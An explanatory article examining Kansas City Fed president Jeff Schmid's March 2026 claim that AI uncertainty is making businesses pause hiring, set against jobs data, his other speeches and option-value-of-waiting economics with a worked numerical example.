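# Jeff Schmid's claim that AI is leading businesses to pause hiring

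## What did Jeff Schmid say, and what was happening to jobs that day?

On Friday 6 March 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said that artificial intelligence was leading some American businesses to pause before hiring, and that an aging population was changing the labor market. His bank is one of the 12 regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The regional presidents help set interest rates, so their views on why companies are not hiring can affect what people pay to borrow. Hiring had been weak since at least the previous year, and economists disagreed about the cause. On the morning of Schmid's remark the government had published an unexpectedly bad jobs report.

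### The remark

The fullest account is Ann Saphir's Reuters article, *Fed's Schmid says hiring is on pause amid AI, aging*, which quotes two passages. In the one about AI, Schmid said the technology had "a lot of different elements to it" and that "businesses in particular are starting to pause". Schmid added that "we're taking a pause before we hire the next person" in order to ask "what is the skill set we need". "We" probably means employers, whose words Schmid was acting out, but it could also include the Kansas City Fed, which employs nearly 2,000 people.

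In the other passage, Schmid spoke of "a real structural thing going on" and attributed it to fiscal policy (government taxing and spending) and to "the baby boomer class retiring out". Baby boomers were born between 1946 and 1964, so the youngest turn 62 in 2026. Schmid did not explain in the quotation how fiscal policy was connected with jobs. Schmid may have meant cuts to the federal workforce, but that is a guess.

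These claims are about different things. An employer who pauses hiring still has work that needs doing and is deciding what kind of person should do it. A retirement takes a worker out of the market, and if too few younger people enter it, a company that is eager to hire may find nobody. A third possibility, much discussed in 2026, is that a company gives the work to AI and no longer needs the person. Schmid did not say that this was happening, and a business that asks which skills it needs presumably still expects to hire someone. On 29 May, according to investingLive's (2026) summary, he said that some evidence showed AI depressing hiring but that it was not driving firing.

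For months, though, outsiders can't tell a postponed hire from an abandoned one. The job stays empty in both cases, and sometimes even the employer doesn't know whether anyone will fill it.

In the quotations, Schmid also did not say how many businesses were pausing hiring, in which industries, or for how long. "Some businesses" is Saphir's sensible paraphrase. The headline, which describes hiring as "on pause", is much broader than anything in Schmid's quoted words.

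According to Newsquawk's *Fed's Schmid (2028 Voter, Hawk) says businesses are pausing on hiring* (2026), Schmid also described the labor market as under "structural, not cyclical strain", and investingLive (2026) carried almost the same words. Both services send headlines to financial traders. Neither presented the words as a direct quotation, and the wording is so close that both may have taken it from a single feed, so the two headlines are weaker confirmation than they look. Neither service mentioned AI in its summary of the remarks, so the link between AI and the pause rests on Saphir's report, which quotes Schmid directly.

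It is unclear where Schmid was speaking. FX Blue, a site for currency traders, lists a Schmid speech for 16:30 that day without a title or a place. In Newsquawk's other headlines from the appearance, Schmid said that he would miss Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and that it was probably good for the governors in Washington to have more votes than the regional presidents. This range of subjects suggests an interview or a question session more than a prepared text. The public record consists of a few quoted sentences and some paraphrased headlines, with no transcript or recording. Even specialists seem to have overlooked the appearance. *Fed Preview* (Cooper, 2026), which collected Fed officials' comments ahead of their meeting of 17 and 18 March, includes remarks that several others made on 6 March, but its entry on Schmid covers only a speech from February. The limited record is a reason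 to test Schmid's general idea rather than rely heavily on any one word.

### Schmid and the Tenth District

Schmid came to the Federal Reserve from banking. He is a Nebraskan with a degree in business administration, and he started in 1981 as a field examiner for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and inspects many banks. He was president of American National Bank from 1989 to 2007 and then ran Mutual of Omaha Bank until 2019, according to investingLive's biography. He also led a foundation for training bankers at Southern Methodist University before joining the Kansas City Fed in August 2023, according to the Hoover Institution (2026).

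The job brings a seat on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. All 12 regional presidents attend its meetings and join the discussion, but most of them vote only in some years. Schmid voted in 2025 and votes next in 2028, so he did not have a vote when he made the remark on 6 March.

Schmid's bank serves the Tenth District, which covers Colorado, Kansas, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Wyoming, and parts of Missouri and New Mexico. Speaking in Denver three days before the hiring remark, Schmid described spending a lot of time talking to business and community leaders across the region and taking what they say to the FOMC, according to the text the Kansas City Fed published. At an October forum in Omaha, the Kansas City Fed reported, Schmid called such gatherings vital for understanding how different people experience the economy. The bank also visits factories, and photographs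 in the Kansas City Fed's *Making a Connection* show a group from the bank at a food plant in Albuquerque in February 2026. In *The Economic Outlook, Monetary Policy and the Fed's Balance Sheet*, a speech given in Albuquerque that month, Schmid (2026) presented this regional input as a defining feature of the American central bank.

Other presidents work the same way. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed, whose remarks Cooper also collected, said in February that businesses in North Dakota had just told him they were fully staffed, which he had not heard in ten years. He did not want to overreact, but the comment made him wonder whether the labor market was weaker than the statistics indicated.

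An employer knows why a job is vacant, and official statistics mostly do not record the reason. Conversations with employers may well reveal a change in how companies think about hiring before it is visible in any data. But the people who attend a Federal Reserve forum are not a random sample of employers, and an executive who has put off a hire because sales are slow may find it more flattering to blame AI. Schmid's account of what businesses are doing is worth following up, but it needs checking against statistics.

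### Hiring, firing and two kinds of weakness

The usual measure of hiring is the hires rate, the number of people hired in a month as a share of all employees. A company with 200 employees that hires six people in a month has a hires rate of 3 percent. Statisticians calculate the layoff rate the same way.

As the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) recounts, Powell described the economy in September 2025 as a "low-firing, low-hiring environment". Firms had cut back sharply on recruiting but were also letting fewer people go, whereas dismissals normally rise in a weak labor market. Under these conditions, most people with jobs are fairly safe, but people without one have trouble finding one. The AI-related pause Schmid described would fit this pattern well, but so would a pause for almost any other reason, including tariffs, high interest rates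 or the war with Iran that was then driving up the price of oil.

Schmid's word "structural" comes from an old distinction in economics between cyclical and structural changes. Cyclical weakness arises when customers spend less, so companies need fewer workers. It tends to pass when spending recovers, and lower interest rates are meant to speed that recovery by making it cheaper to borrow and spend. A structural change is a lasting change in the number of workers, their skills or the technology they use. Lower interest rates do not reverse the aging of the workforce, for example.

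This distinction is easily confused with the one between the supply of workers and the demand for them. In remarks that Cooper quotes, Christopher Waller, a Fed governor in Washington, explained in February how to tell a fall in supply from a fall in demand. If supply has fallen, vacancies should rise, employers should bid up wages, and job seekers should find work easily. The opposite should happen if demand has fallen. Waller thought the evidence fit the second case, and concluded that demand had dropped more than supply.

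Waller's signs of weak demand for workers would count against only part of Schmid's claim. Retiring baby boomers reduce the supply of workers, so those signs bear directly on whether retirement is the main explanation. But a company that stops hiring while it works out what AI can do has reduced its demand for workers, for a reason unrelated to slow sales. An AI pause would therefore look like weak demand in the statistics, even though it would be structural, or at least not cyclical. The two parts of Schmid's remark need separate evidence.

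### The jobs report of 6 March

At 8:30 that morning in Washington, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had released its February figures in *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers had 92,000 fewer people on their payrolls than in January, and the unemployment rate had risen from 4.3 to 4.4 percent. Forecasters had expected a gain, which Paul Wiseman's *US lost a surprising 92,000 jobs last month* (2026) put at 60,000 and the poll in Fox Business' *US economy shed 92,000 jobs in February, well below expectations* (2026) put at 59,000. The bureau also cut its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 69,000 jobs, changing December's reported gain of 48,000 to a loss of 17,000 and lowering January's gain slightly to 126,000.

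The headline figure overstated the underlying job loss. More than 30,000 nurses and other staff of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, had been on strike in California and Hawaii, and the payroll survey does not count strikers who receive no pay for the period it covers. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) attributed about a third of the month's loss to strikes. Without them, the loss would have been nearer 60,000. Harsh winter weather probably reduced construction employment too. The payroll figure is also an estimate from a sample of employers, and the bureau says a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The first estimate of the loss was smaller than that, so it was not certain that employment had fallen.

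Schmid's fellow policymakers drew different lessons from the report that day. Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said it "has got my attention" but suggested averaging it with January's much stronger one. Governor Stephen Miran said the labor market "could use more support from monetary policy", which makes sense if the weakness is largely cyclical. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed called the figures a "tough miss" but remained more concerned about inflation.

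The two months averaged a gain of 17,000 jobs a month. That would have been alarming a few years earlier, but by 2026 the economy needed far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. In a longer version of his story, Wiseman cited an estimate by Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, that this threshold, known as breakeven employment growth, was between zero and 50,000 jobs a month. Wiseman cited retirements and deportations as the reasons for the decline.

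Brusuelas also explained weak hiring much as Schmid did. He said companies had spent heavily on new technology and wanted to see how much their existing staff could produce before hiring young people they might then have to let go. He went further than Schmid, though, in expecting AI to leave companies needing fewer workers, especially at entry level. His comments show that the idea of an AI pause was circulating among economists that day and did not depend on conversations in the Tenth District.

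The jobs report itself could hardly confirm such a pause, because its payroll figure is the number of people who started jobs minus the number who left. If two people retire from a company of 100 and the company puts off replacing them, its payroll falls by two without any dismissals, and the statistics look the same whether the cause was AI, tariffs or a shortage of applicants. Some of the unemployment figures do fit a job market that is hard to enter. The number of people out of work for 27 weeks or more was 1.9 million, up from 1.5 million a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people looking for a first job had risen from 673,000 to 805,000. The number who had lost a job or finished a temporary one also rose, but by a smaller proportion.

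A direct count of February's hires came out at the end of March. Fortune (2026) quoted Nicole Bachaud, an economist at the job site ZipRecruiter, as saying that hires were at their lowest since 2014, apart from the dip in 2020. She blamed this partly on the weather and partly on delayed retirements, which were keeping jobs from opening up for newcomers. The delayed retirements do not fit well with Schmid's description of baby boomers leaving.

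The estimate of February's job losses grew as more employers sent in their answers. It rose from 92,000 to 133,000 and then to 156,000 by the April edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 8 May. The last figure is large enough to be statistically significant. The revisions differed greatly from one industry to another.

| Change in jobs, February 2026 (thousands) | First estimate, 6 March | Revised estimate, 8 May |
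|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm employers | −92 | −156 |
| Private education and health services | −34 | −49 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −11 | −46 |
| Leisure and hospitality | −27 | −31 |
| Information | −11 | −23 |
| Construction | −11 | −21 |
| Manufacturing | −12 | +1 |
| Financial activities | +10 | +2 |
| Professional and business services | −5 | +4 |

More than half of the extra loss was in transportation and warehousing, where uncertainty about AI's effect on office work seems an unlikely cause. It is a more likely cause in the information industry, which includes software publishing, data processing, film and telecommunications, and where the loss doubled. But professional and business services, which includes lawyers, accountants and consultants, went from a small loss to a small gain. One month of industry totals is a crude measure of AI's effect on jobs, and these totals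 give no clear evidence for or against one.

The February figure is not yet final. Once a year the bureau adjusts its payroll counts to match nearly complete records from the unemployment insurance system. Theresa Sheehan (2026) reports in *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* that the preliminary adjustment lowers March 2026 employment by 79,000, far less than the 898,000 of the year before, and that the bureau will apply the final version in February 2027.

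## What had he said about AI and hiring before, and what did he say afterwards?

Schmid was already talking about a hiring pause in October 2025, five months before the March remark, but he did not connect it with AI. Over the following year he gave several explanations for weak hiring. From November 2025 he mostly treated it as structural, but the weight he gave to AI as a cause rose and then fell. By autumn 2026 he was discussing AI mainly as a reason for higher prices.

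### Before the remark

On 6 October 2025, Schmid saw a pause in the labor market and said businesses were trying to delay hiring to get through "the current situation", according to the headlines in investingLive's *Fed's Schmid*. The site's writer interpreted "the current situation" as a diplomatic reference to the White House's volatile policies. Whatever its cause, the pause sounds temporary, because a company that delays hiring to get through a situation expects the situation to end.

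In his prepared speech that day, as published by the Kansas City Fed, Schmid did not mention companies delaying hiring. He mentioned AI only as part of an investment boom that had helped software spending grow at a record pace. Employers had added about 25,000 jobs a month since April, compared with more than 200,000 a month over the previous three years, and he saw a growing risk of a sharper decline. He took the cooling labor market as a sign that interest rates were restraining the economy a little, and said it was why he had voted for a rate cut in September. This was largely a cyclical explanation, since it implied that lower rates would help.

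By 14 November his explanation had changed. In *Maintaining the Balance in Monetary Policy* (2025), a speech to an energy conference in Denver, Schmid said that any cracks in the labor market more likely than not came from "structural changes in technology and immigration policy". He used this to argue against further rate cuts. He explained that with baby boomers retiring and fewer immigrants arriving, the workforce was growing more slowly, so there were fewer new jobs but also fewer people looking for them. He didn't explain the role of technology. A government shutdown had interrupted the official statistics, and he stressed how much he was learning from local businesses instead. But he cited none of them on technology and jobs.

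Schmid repeated the sentence about technology and immigration policy almost word for word in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (2026), a speech to the Economic Club of Kansas City on 15 January 2026. This time he had some evidence for it. He said that almost every firm he had talked to was interested in AI and was "weighing any increase in head count against an AI alternative".

Schmid's January remark went further in one respect than his remark of 6 March. In January he described companies comparing a new employee with an AI system, which could lead them to decide they don't need the employee, while in March he described them postponing a hire. But he did not say how often the companies chose AI. "Almost every firm" is also less informative than it sounds, because few executives would probably have told a Federal Reserve president in early 2026 that they had no interest in AI.

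AI was also the last of several explanations in the January speech. Schmid attributed a large part of the slowdown in job growth to federal workers leaving the government. (This makes it a little more likely that he meant federal job cuts when he mentioned fiscal policy on 6 March, although in a speech on 3 March he had used the term for tax refunds and investment incentives.) He also suggested that companies could now let people leave without replacing them because they still had plenty of staff from the labor hoarding of 2022 and 2023, when they had kept as many workers as they could for fear of not finding new ones. Businesses in his region had told him that they were shrinking mainly through departures rather than layoffs.

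Schmid argued that the labor market's problems were structural, but alongside lasting causes he cited labor hoarding, which is temporary. A company with too many workers eventually runs down the surplus and has to start hiring again.

On 11 February, Schmid told local business leaders that the country would "need elements of AI to bolster the lower workforce numbers", according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Fed’s Schmid tells Albuquerque leaders AI could ‘bolster’ workforce*. He also asked what the jobs of the future would be, and said that schools and training programs would have to prepare people for different work. He was then treating skills as a problem for educators, whereas in March he said that employers did not know what skills they needed.

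According to investingLive's (2026) summary of his prepared remarks in Albuquerque, Schmid said that recent productivity gains might be due partly to workers staying in their jobs longer, and not only to technology.

In Denver on 3 March, Schmid said his audience might be expecting him to discuss AI, then turned to the aging of the population, which he considered an equally important transformation. AI "might be necessary to offset the drain on growth from a smaller workforce", he said in the text published by the Kansas City Fed. He said the drop in hiring had largely matched a drop in new workers, caused by lower immigration and more retirements. He did not mention companies holding back on hiring because of AI, though three days later he said they were pausing it for that reason.

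He may not have changed his mind in those three days. In both October and March, the word "pause" appears in reports of what he said aloud but not in the speeches he prepared at about the same time. He may more freely repeat what businesses have told him when he speaks without a script.

### After the remark

On 31 March Schmid gave a speech to the Rotary Club of Oklahoma City, *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (2026). It has the same title as his January speech but gives AI a different role. He acknowledged a "very low pace of hiring" and said that job growth had averaged nearly zero for six months. He attributed this to the working-age population, which had hardly grown either, so the economy needed few new jobs to keep unemployment stable. He saw some risks to employment in a period of structural change, and traced them to aging and slower labor-force growth. He mentioned AI as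 a driver of business investment, and cited his staff's finding that AI was not the main cause of faster productivity growth.

Schmid did not mention the AI pause in a speech that dealt directly with low hiring, less than four weeks after he had described it. He may have discussed it when he took questions afterwards, but the published text does not include his answers. He returned to the idea two months later.

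Schmid's fullest statement on AI and jobs came in *The Local and the Global in Monetary Policy* (2026), which he delivered at a conference in Reykjavik on 29 May. He said the reports from his district did not give him the sense that AI was replacing workers. He found "the anecdotal evidence is more supportive" of the idea that AI was depressing hiring, because many companies were excited about the possibility of producing more without adding staff. This again differs from the pause he described on 6 March, in which companies were trying to work out whom to hire next rather than hoping to hire no one.

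Schmid then gave a reason to doubt that AI explained much. He said most industries had reduced their headcount over the past year, regardless of how quickly they were adopting AI. Health care was the main exception. Together with social assistance, it had added 650,000 jobs while the whole economy added 250,000, so all other industries combined had lost about 400,000. If AI were the main cause of those losses, the industries using it most should have lost more jobs than the rest.

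This is a sensible test of whether AI is replacing workers, but a weak test of whether it is making companies wait. A company might put off hiring because it has not adopted AI yet and does not know what AI will be able to do. It would count as a low adopter, and its missing hires would look like evidence that AI was not responsible. However, a cause unrelated to AI would also be expected to produce a decline across most industries, and Schmid offered two: the end of labor hoarding and slow growth in the number of workers.

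He concluded that the labor market was in balance and that the disruptions of AI were "yet unrealized". That is a little hard to reconcile with his anecdotes about hiring, unless by disruption he meant people losing their jobs. A hiring pause could still hurt people looking for a first job.

Over the summer, Schmid turned his attention to AI investment. On 4 August he said the economy was performing well apart from inflation, and that AI investment was pushing up inflation in a way the Fed could not ignore (Derby, 2026, *Fed's Schmid calls for tighter monetary policy*). That week he also asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big'*). Governments felt forced to rescue the largest banks for this reason in the 2008 financial crisis. In October he said the labor market was still in good shape,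 according to a German news report (*Schmid von der Fed warnt*, 2026).

He gave a similar assessment in Hawaii on 15 November, at a conference for credit union managers. EconoTimes' *Kansas City Fed President Jeff Schmid Says Inflation Remains Too High* (2026) reported that he considered the labor market largely balanced, with wages growing at around 3 percent and about one available job for each job seeker. Tony's Kansas City, a local blog, reproduced five paragraphs of the speech in *Kansas City Fed Honcho Shares EPIC Inflation Explanation* (2026). In them, Schmid assumes that the labor market is not contributing to inflation and attributes it to energy, durable goods, the construction of AI infrastructure, and health care. He said that PC prices had risen 10 percent and that demand from AI was causing some of the pressure on electronics prices. He had also heard about competition for steel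 and skilled construction workers, so AI seemed to be increasing the demand for labor, at least in construction.

This shift from hiring to prices may just reflect higher inflation in November than in January, since a central banker who is worried about inflation will naturally talk about how AI affects prices. A balanced labor market is also compatible with an AI pause. If companies want fewer new workers and fewer people are looking for work, there can still be about one job for each job seeker with very little hiring.

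Schmid's view that the hiring slowdown was structural changed less than the causes he gave for it. He stressed technology and immigration policy in November and January, then aging and slow labor-force growth in March. Any of these causes would support his view that lower interest rates could not do much for hiring, so he could argue this without working out how much of the slowdown was due to AI. His statements are therefore better evidence that he heard companies talking about AI than that AI was a major cause of weak hiring.

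### Can AI both reduce hiring and make up for a shortage of workers?

In Reykjavik Schmid said that AI might be holding back hiring, and also that an aging society with too few workers would need it. Both claims rest on the idea that AI lets a company produce the same amount with fewer people. Whether this is welcome depends on how many workers are available.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 jobs, customers keep buying the same amount, and retirements will shrink the workforce to 97 over the next few years. If AI raises output per worker by about 3 percent over the same years, 97 people can do the work of 100. Companies hire less than they used to, but nobody is unemployed as a result. If AI raises output before anyone retires, companies want only 97 workers and three people are out of work. If AI comes too late, companies have 100 jobs and only 97 people to fill them.

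Schmid's statements fit together best if AI first makes businesses hesitate to hire and helps them later. In Albuquerque he spoke of needing AI "as we go forward", and in Denver he hoped it would "eventually" allow the economy to grow without inflation, but said "we are not there yet". A company that pauses hiring gets no extra output from AI while it waits, so the pause alone does not relieve a shortage of workers. It can help only if the company uses the time to learn what AI can do and then needs fewer replacements when its older employees retire. His comments about prices fit the same order, since building AI infrastructure uses materials and skilled labor now and any productivity gain comes later.

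But the two changes may happen at very different speeds. According to the projections Schmid cited in Denver, the American workforce is already growing very slowly but will not start shrinking until around the middle of the century. If companies learn within a few years to do without many of the people they would have hired, AI will have arrived too early, while the workforce is still about as large as it is today. Retirements would soften the effect, because a company can leave a retiree's job empty instead of laying someone off, but that would not help people looking for work.

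The workers companies decide not to hire would also have to be useful where there is a shortage. In Reykjavik, Schmid questioned whether there would be enough workers for health care, including care for the elderly, which had recently been adding about 300,000 aides a year and which he thought might draw workers away from childcare. If an insurance company uses AI instead of hiring a junior analyst, that helps a nursing home find an aide only if the would-be analyst takes a job in care. The alternative, which Schmid called more optimistic, is for AI and robotics to make care work itself more productive. In November he described a balance of one job for each job seeker across the economy, but even then there could be too few openings for young office workers and too few applicants at nursing homes.

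## Why would uncertainty about AI lead a firm to postpone hiring?

A company can gain by leaving a job empty for a while, even if it has work that needs doing and enough money to pay someone to do it. Recruiting and training cost money that the company can't get back if the job later disappears. If it expects to learn soon whether AI will take over much of the work, it may do better to wait until it knows, since it can still hire then. Economists call the gain from holding off the option value of waiting.

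### A worked example

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to hire an analyst. Recruiting and training the analyst would cost $30,000, and in the first year the analyst's work would bring in $15,000 more than the company pays in wages. At the end of that year, the company finds out how AI has affected the job. There is an even chance that the job stays the same, in which case the hire is worth a further $60,000 over the following years. Otherwise, the job changes so much that the company lets the analyst go, at a cost of $10,000. For simplicity, a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today.

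In thousands of dollars, hiring now is worth

15 − 30 + (0.5 × 60) − (0.5 × 10) = 10.

The hire makes money on average, so a company that had to hire now or never would hire. But this company can also wait a year and hire only if the job survives, which is worth

0.5 × (60 − 30) = 15.

So the firm waits. It loses the first year's surplus of 15 but avoids a 50% chance of wasting 40 (30 on hiring the analyst and 10 on letting them go). Avoiding that risk is worth 20, so waiting is better by 5.

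The uncertainty alone explains the delay, so the company does not have to be pessimistic about AI to postpone hiring. Suppose it knew for certain that the job would be worth 25 after the first year, the average of the two uncertain outcomes. Hiring now would still be worth 10, while waiting would be worth nothing, because the company would not pay 30 a year later to fill a job worth 25. It would therefore hire at once.

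Other changes to the numbers also alter the decision.

| Version of the example (thousands of dollars) | Hire now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| Later value is a certain 25 | 10 | 0 | Hire |
| Hiring and training cost 10 instead of 30 | 30 | 25 | Hire |
| First-year surplus is 25 instead of 15 | 20 | 15 | Hire |
| Job is worth 200 instead of 60 if it survives | 80 | 85 | Wait |

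The company hires now if the first-year surplus is above 20. An experienced analyst who is useful from the first week might produce that much, while a graduate who spends most of the year learning might not. Waiting could therefore hurt beginners most, even if no company had given their work to AI.

In the last row, the job is worth far more if it survives, but that doesn't make the company hire sooner, because it can wait and still collect the 200. Waiting costs it only the first year's surplus, which has not changed.

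### From machines to workers

This reasoning comes from the study of investment in buildings and machines. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, used it to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) wrote that an investor who cannot reverse a project has to weigh the extra returns from starting early against the information gained by waiting. Bernanke's (1980) working paper of the same title gives a rule of thumb that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. For the analyst, that means comparing 15 with 0.5 × 40, or 20.

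Bernanke also showed that only possible bad news affects the timing, so the job worth 200 gets no priority. An investor may sensibly postpone a project with a very large expected profit but go ahead with one that has a small profit and little chance of regret.

One of Bernanke's examples is close to what Schmid described. Oil exporters form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Businesses in an importing country can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but can't convert one kind into the other later. Investment can collapse because businesses are afraid of buying the wrong kind, even though buying machines looks better than leaving the money idle. Similarly, an employer asking "what is the skill set we need" may be sure that it needs to hire somebody but not know whom.

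Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats hiring, like buying equipment or launching a product, as a decision of this kind. A company can dismiss an employee more easily than it can resell a custom-built factory, but it still loses what it spent on recruitment and training. The more these cost, the stronger the case for waiting.

*The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2009) presents a model of the whole economy in which companies hire when business is good enough, fire when it is bad enough, and otherwise do neither, because hiring and firing are both costly. When uncertainty rises, the range of conditions in which companies do neither gets wider, so some that would have hired or fired hold off. The result resembles the low-hire, low-fire labor market of 2025 and 2026.

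Bloom simulated a large, temporary rise in uncertainty and found that hiring fell sharply for about four months, then recovered quickly as companies made the hires they had put off. Bloom also studied 17 jumps in stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After these jumps, industrial production typically fell by about 1 percent within four months and was rebounding by the seventh month.

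The Atlanta Fed (2025) reported in May 2025 that executives planned to slow hiring by an average of 13 percent over six months because of uncertainty about government policy. More than 5 percent of firms planned to cut hiring by at least 90 percent until the main uncertainties cleared up. This supports the general idea that uncertainty delays hiring, but the executives were worried about policy, and uncertainty about AI has no obvious end date, unlike uncertainty about a trade dispute or a terrorist attack.

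### Does the theory apply to AI?

Three weeks before Schmid's remark, the economist Yongseok Shin made almost the same argument and explained it more fully. Shin teaches at Washington University in St. Louis and is a research fellow at the St. Louis Fed. In Yung's *US Labor Market 'On Pause' Amid AI Uncertainty*, an interview published on 13 February 2026, he said employers were delaying hiring because they did not know how AI would affect productivity. He thought hiring was slow more because companies were waiting to see how AI would change work than because of cyclical weakness, and that the pause could last "several months or even a year".

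According to Shin, companies can slow hiring without proof that AI can replace workers. "People feel like it's coming, and that's actually slowing down their hiring," he told MNI, a financial news service. He added that a chief executive who found AI disappointing would probably not want to be the first to call it overblown and start hiring again. This differs from the option value of waiting because the executive already has the information and is worried about looking foolish. The pause could therefore outlast the uncertainty that started it.

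Shin also thought that fear of AI was making workers reluctant to quit. That would reduce hiring even at companies that had no doubts about AI, because many hires replace people who have left.

Shin's argument is plausible, but the interview contains little direct evidence for it. The survey he described was about older workers using AI to improve their skills, and its results were preliminary. It did not cover employers' reasons for postponing hiring.

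Tewari (2026), of the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, applied the theory in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* to a company deciding whether to deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. A company that installs a system today gets only some of the benefit of later improvements in AI, because upgrading may mean changing suppliers or redesigning the work around the system. Faster progress in AI can therefore make companies slower to commit to it.

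Suppose the company learns nothing extra from running the system. Let ρ be the share of future improvement that a system installed today would capture, and let P be the probability that installing one next year will be profitable. Faster expected progress then favors waiting over deploying whenever P is greater than ρ. For example, if ρ is 30 percent and P is 80 percent, news of faster progress is a reason to wait.

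An employee who learns new tools easily is a bit like a system with a high ρ, since more of the money spent on hiring keeps its value as AI changes. But Tewari's model is about buying AI, and a company that puts off buying AI might hire people to do the work in the meantime. Uncertainty about AI therefore leads to a hiring pause only if the company is willing to leave the work undone for a while or can get its existing staff to do it.

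Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, found signs of this uncertainty in the bond market. They compared American companies by AI exposure, a measure of how many of their workers' tasks AI could do or speed up. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the extra interest that investors demanded from a company rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Yet research they cite found that share prices rose at such companies. Their explanation is that AI gave these companies an option to reorganize their workforces, at an unknown cost and with an unknown chance of success. Shareholders gain a lot if the reorganization succeeds, while lenders are mainly concerned that it could fail. The study shows that investors considered AI's effect on staffing uncertain, but it did not measure whether companies postponed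 hiring.

The most direct evidence against the theory comes from *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), by Juan Reyes, an economist at King's College London. Reyes built a monthly index from the share of newspaper articles that discussed AI, the economy and uncertainty together. He then removed the part of the index that only reflected how much news there was about AI and the economy, and estimated what happened in the United States after an unexpected rise in the remainder.

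Pay and working hours fell, but employment hardly changed. In an August summary in *Uncertainty*, Reyes (2026) estimated that hourly earnings immediately fell by about 0.1 percent and hours by nearly 0.2 percent. Over two years, AI uncertainty accounted for 21.8 percent of the unpredictable variation in wages but only 1.9 percent of that in employment. Reyes concluded that its effect was "not mainly about firms postponing costly hiring or investment". He suggested instead that the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position, and that companies cut hours first because hiring and training are expensive.

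The fall in hours is some evidence against a hiring pause, because existing employees would probably be working longer if companies were leaving jobs empty while demand held up.

The employment result is less damaging because Reyes measured how many people were employed, not how many were hired. In Bloom's model, uncertainty reduces both hiring and firing, so employment can stay fairly steady while jobs become much harder to get. Reyes also found clear declines in employment in information, finance, and professional and business services, where companies have more reason to worry about AI. General news about AI and the economy explained 99 percent of the variation in the index, so the estimates of uncertainty's effects rest on the remaining 1 percent. The data also end in April 2025, almost a year before Schmid spoke. The estimates make it less likely that AI uncertainty was holding back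 hiring across the whole economy, but they don't rule out a pause in a few industries.

### Three motives for not hiring

A company that talks about AI and leaves a job empty may have one of three motives. It may be waiting to learn whether the job will last. It may still need someone but be redefining the skills it wants. Or it may be replacing the worker with AI, with no intention of filling the job. These motives should have different effects elsewhere.

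| What to look at | Waiting for information | Redefining the skills | Replacing the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Few | Some, among people whose skills no longer fit | More, unless enough people leave by themselves |
| Temporary hiring | Rises | Changes little, except to try out new skills | Falls once the AI system works |
| Skills named in job postings | Fewer postings, with similar requirements | Requirements change | Postings for the affected job disappear |
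| Hiring once the uncertainty clears | Rebounds for jobs that survive | Recovers, but different people get the jobs | Stays low for the affected job |

Low layoffs are consistent both with companies waiting to learn more about AI and with companies using it to replace workers. A company that is waiting has little reason to dismiss anyone, since it would have to pay to rehire if AI disappointed. But a company can also replace workers without dismissing them. Hubstaff, a software company, has hired nobody for customer support since 2024, its chief executive told Axios for *AI helps explain why companies aren't hiring — or firing* (2026). A chatbot takes all the basic support questions and can handle about 70 percent of them. The company was still growing and hiring in other departments. Waller likewise said, in a speech the Federal Reserve published in October 2025, that retailers were cutting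 call-center and IT jobs mostly by not replacing people who left, though some might make layoffs the following year.

A company that redefines the skills it needs can lay off some workers while hiring others. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly on AI and the Economy* (2026), Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed recalled Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe saying that he was hiring more coders than he was laying off. He said he was laying off coders whose skills had not advanced. Stripe would not have needed so many new coders if AI had simply replaced them.

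Temporary hiring is a better way to tell whether companies are waiting to hire or replacing workers with AI. In the worked example, suppose the company could hire a temporary analyst who earned it $5,000 more than the analyst's pay, with no costs for training or for ending the job. The company would gain that $5,000 and keep the option to hire later, worth $15,000, for a total of $20,000. That is more than it would get by leaving the job empty or by hiring permanently. But temporary hiring would also rise if companies were uncertain about tariffs or sales, so an increase would point to AI only if it were concentrated in jobs with high AI exposure.

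Job postings are the best place to look for redefined skills, because employers have to tell applicants what they want. But an employer that is still working this out may post nothing, which makes it look the same as one waiting for information. Daly described companies at this stage to Axios in February 2026. In *How the San Francisco Fed is seeing AI reshape hiring* (2026), she said they were more worried about hiring the "wrong workers" than about hiring too many. They wanted to learn what AI could and couldn't do, she said, and "once we figure that out, then we can think about hiring."

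Schmid's 6 March remark, like Daly's, fits a mixture of waiting and redefining, while Schmid's January comment is closer to replacement. Companies can move from one motive to another or have several at once. Columbia Business School's summary of research by Wei Cai lists both lower hiring and a search for AI skills among the responses to ChatGPT's release.

The most informative test would be whether hiring recovers after the uncertainty clears, but a weak recovery would not prove that companies had been replacing workers all along, because even a company that was only waiting may never hire. Suppose 100 companies like the one in the example each postpone hiring an analyst, and a year later half of them find that they still need one. Only 50 analysts get jobs. If all 100 companies had hired at once, half would have let their analysts go by then, and the same number would be employed. The pause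 deprives 100 people of a year of work, but the lasting loss of 50 jobs is due to AI.

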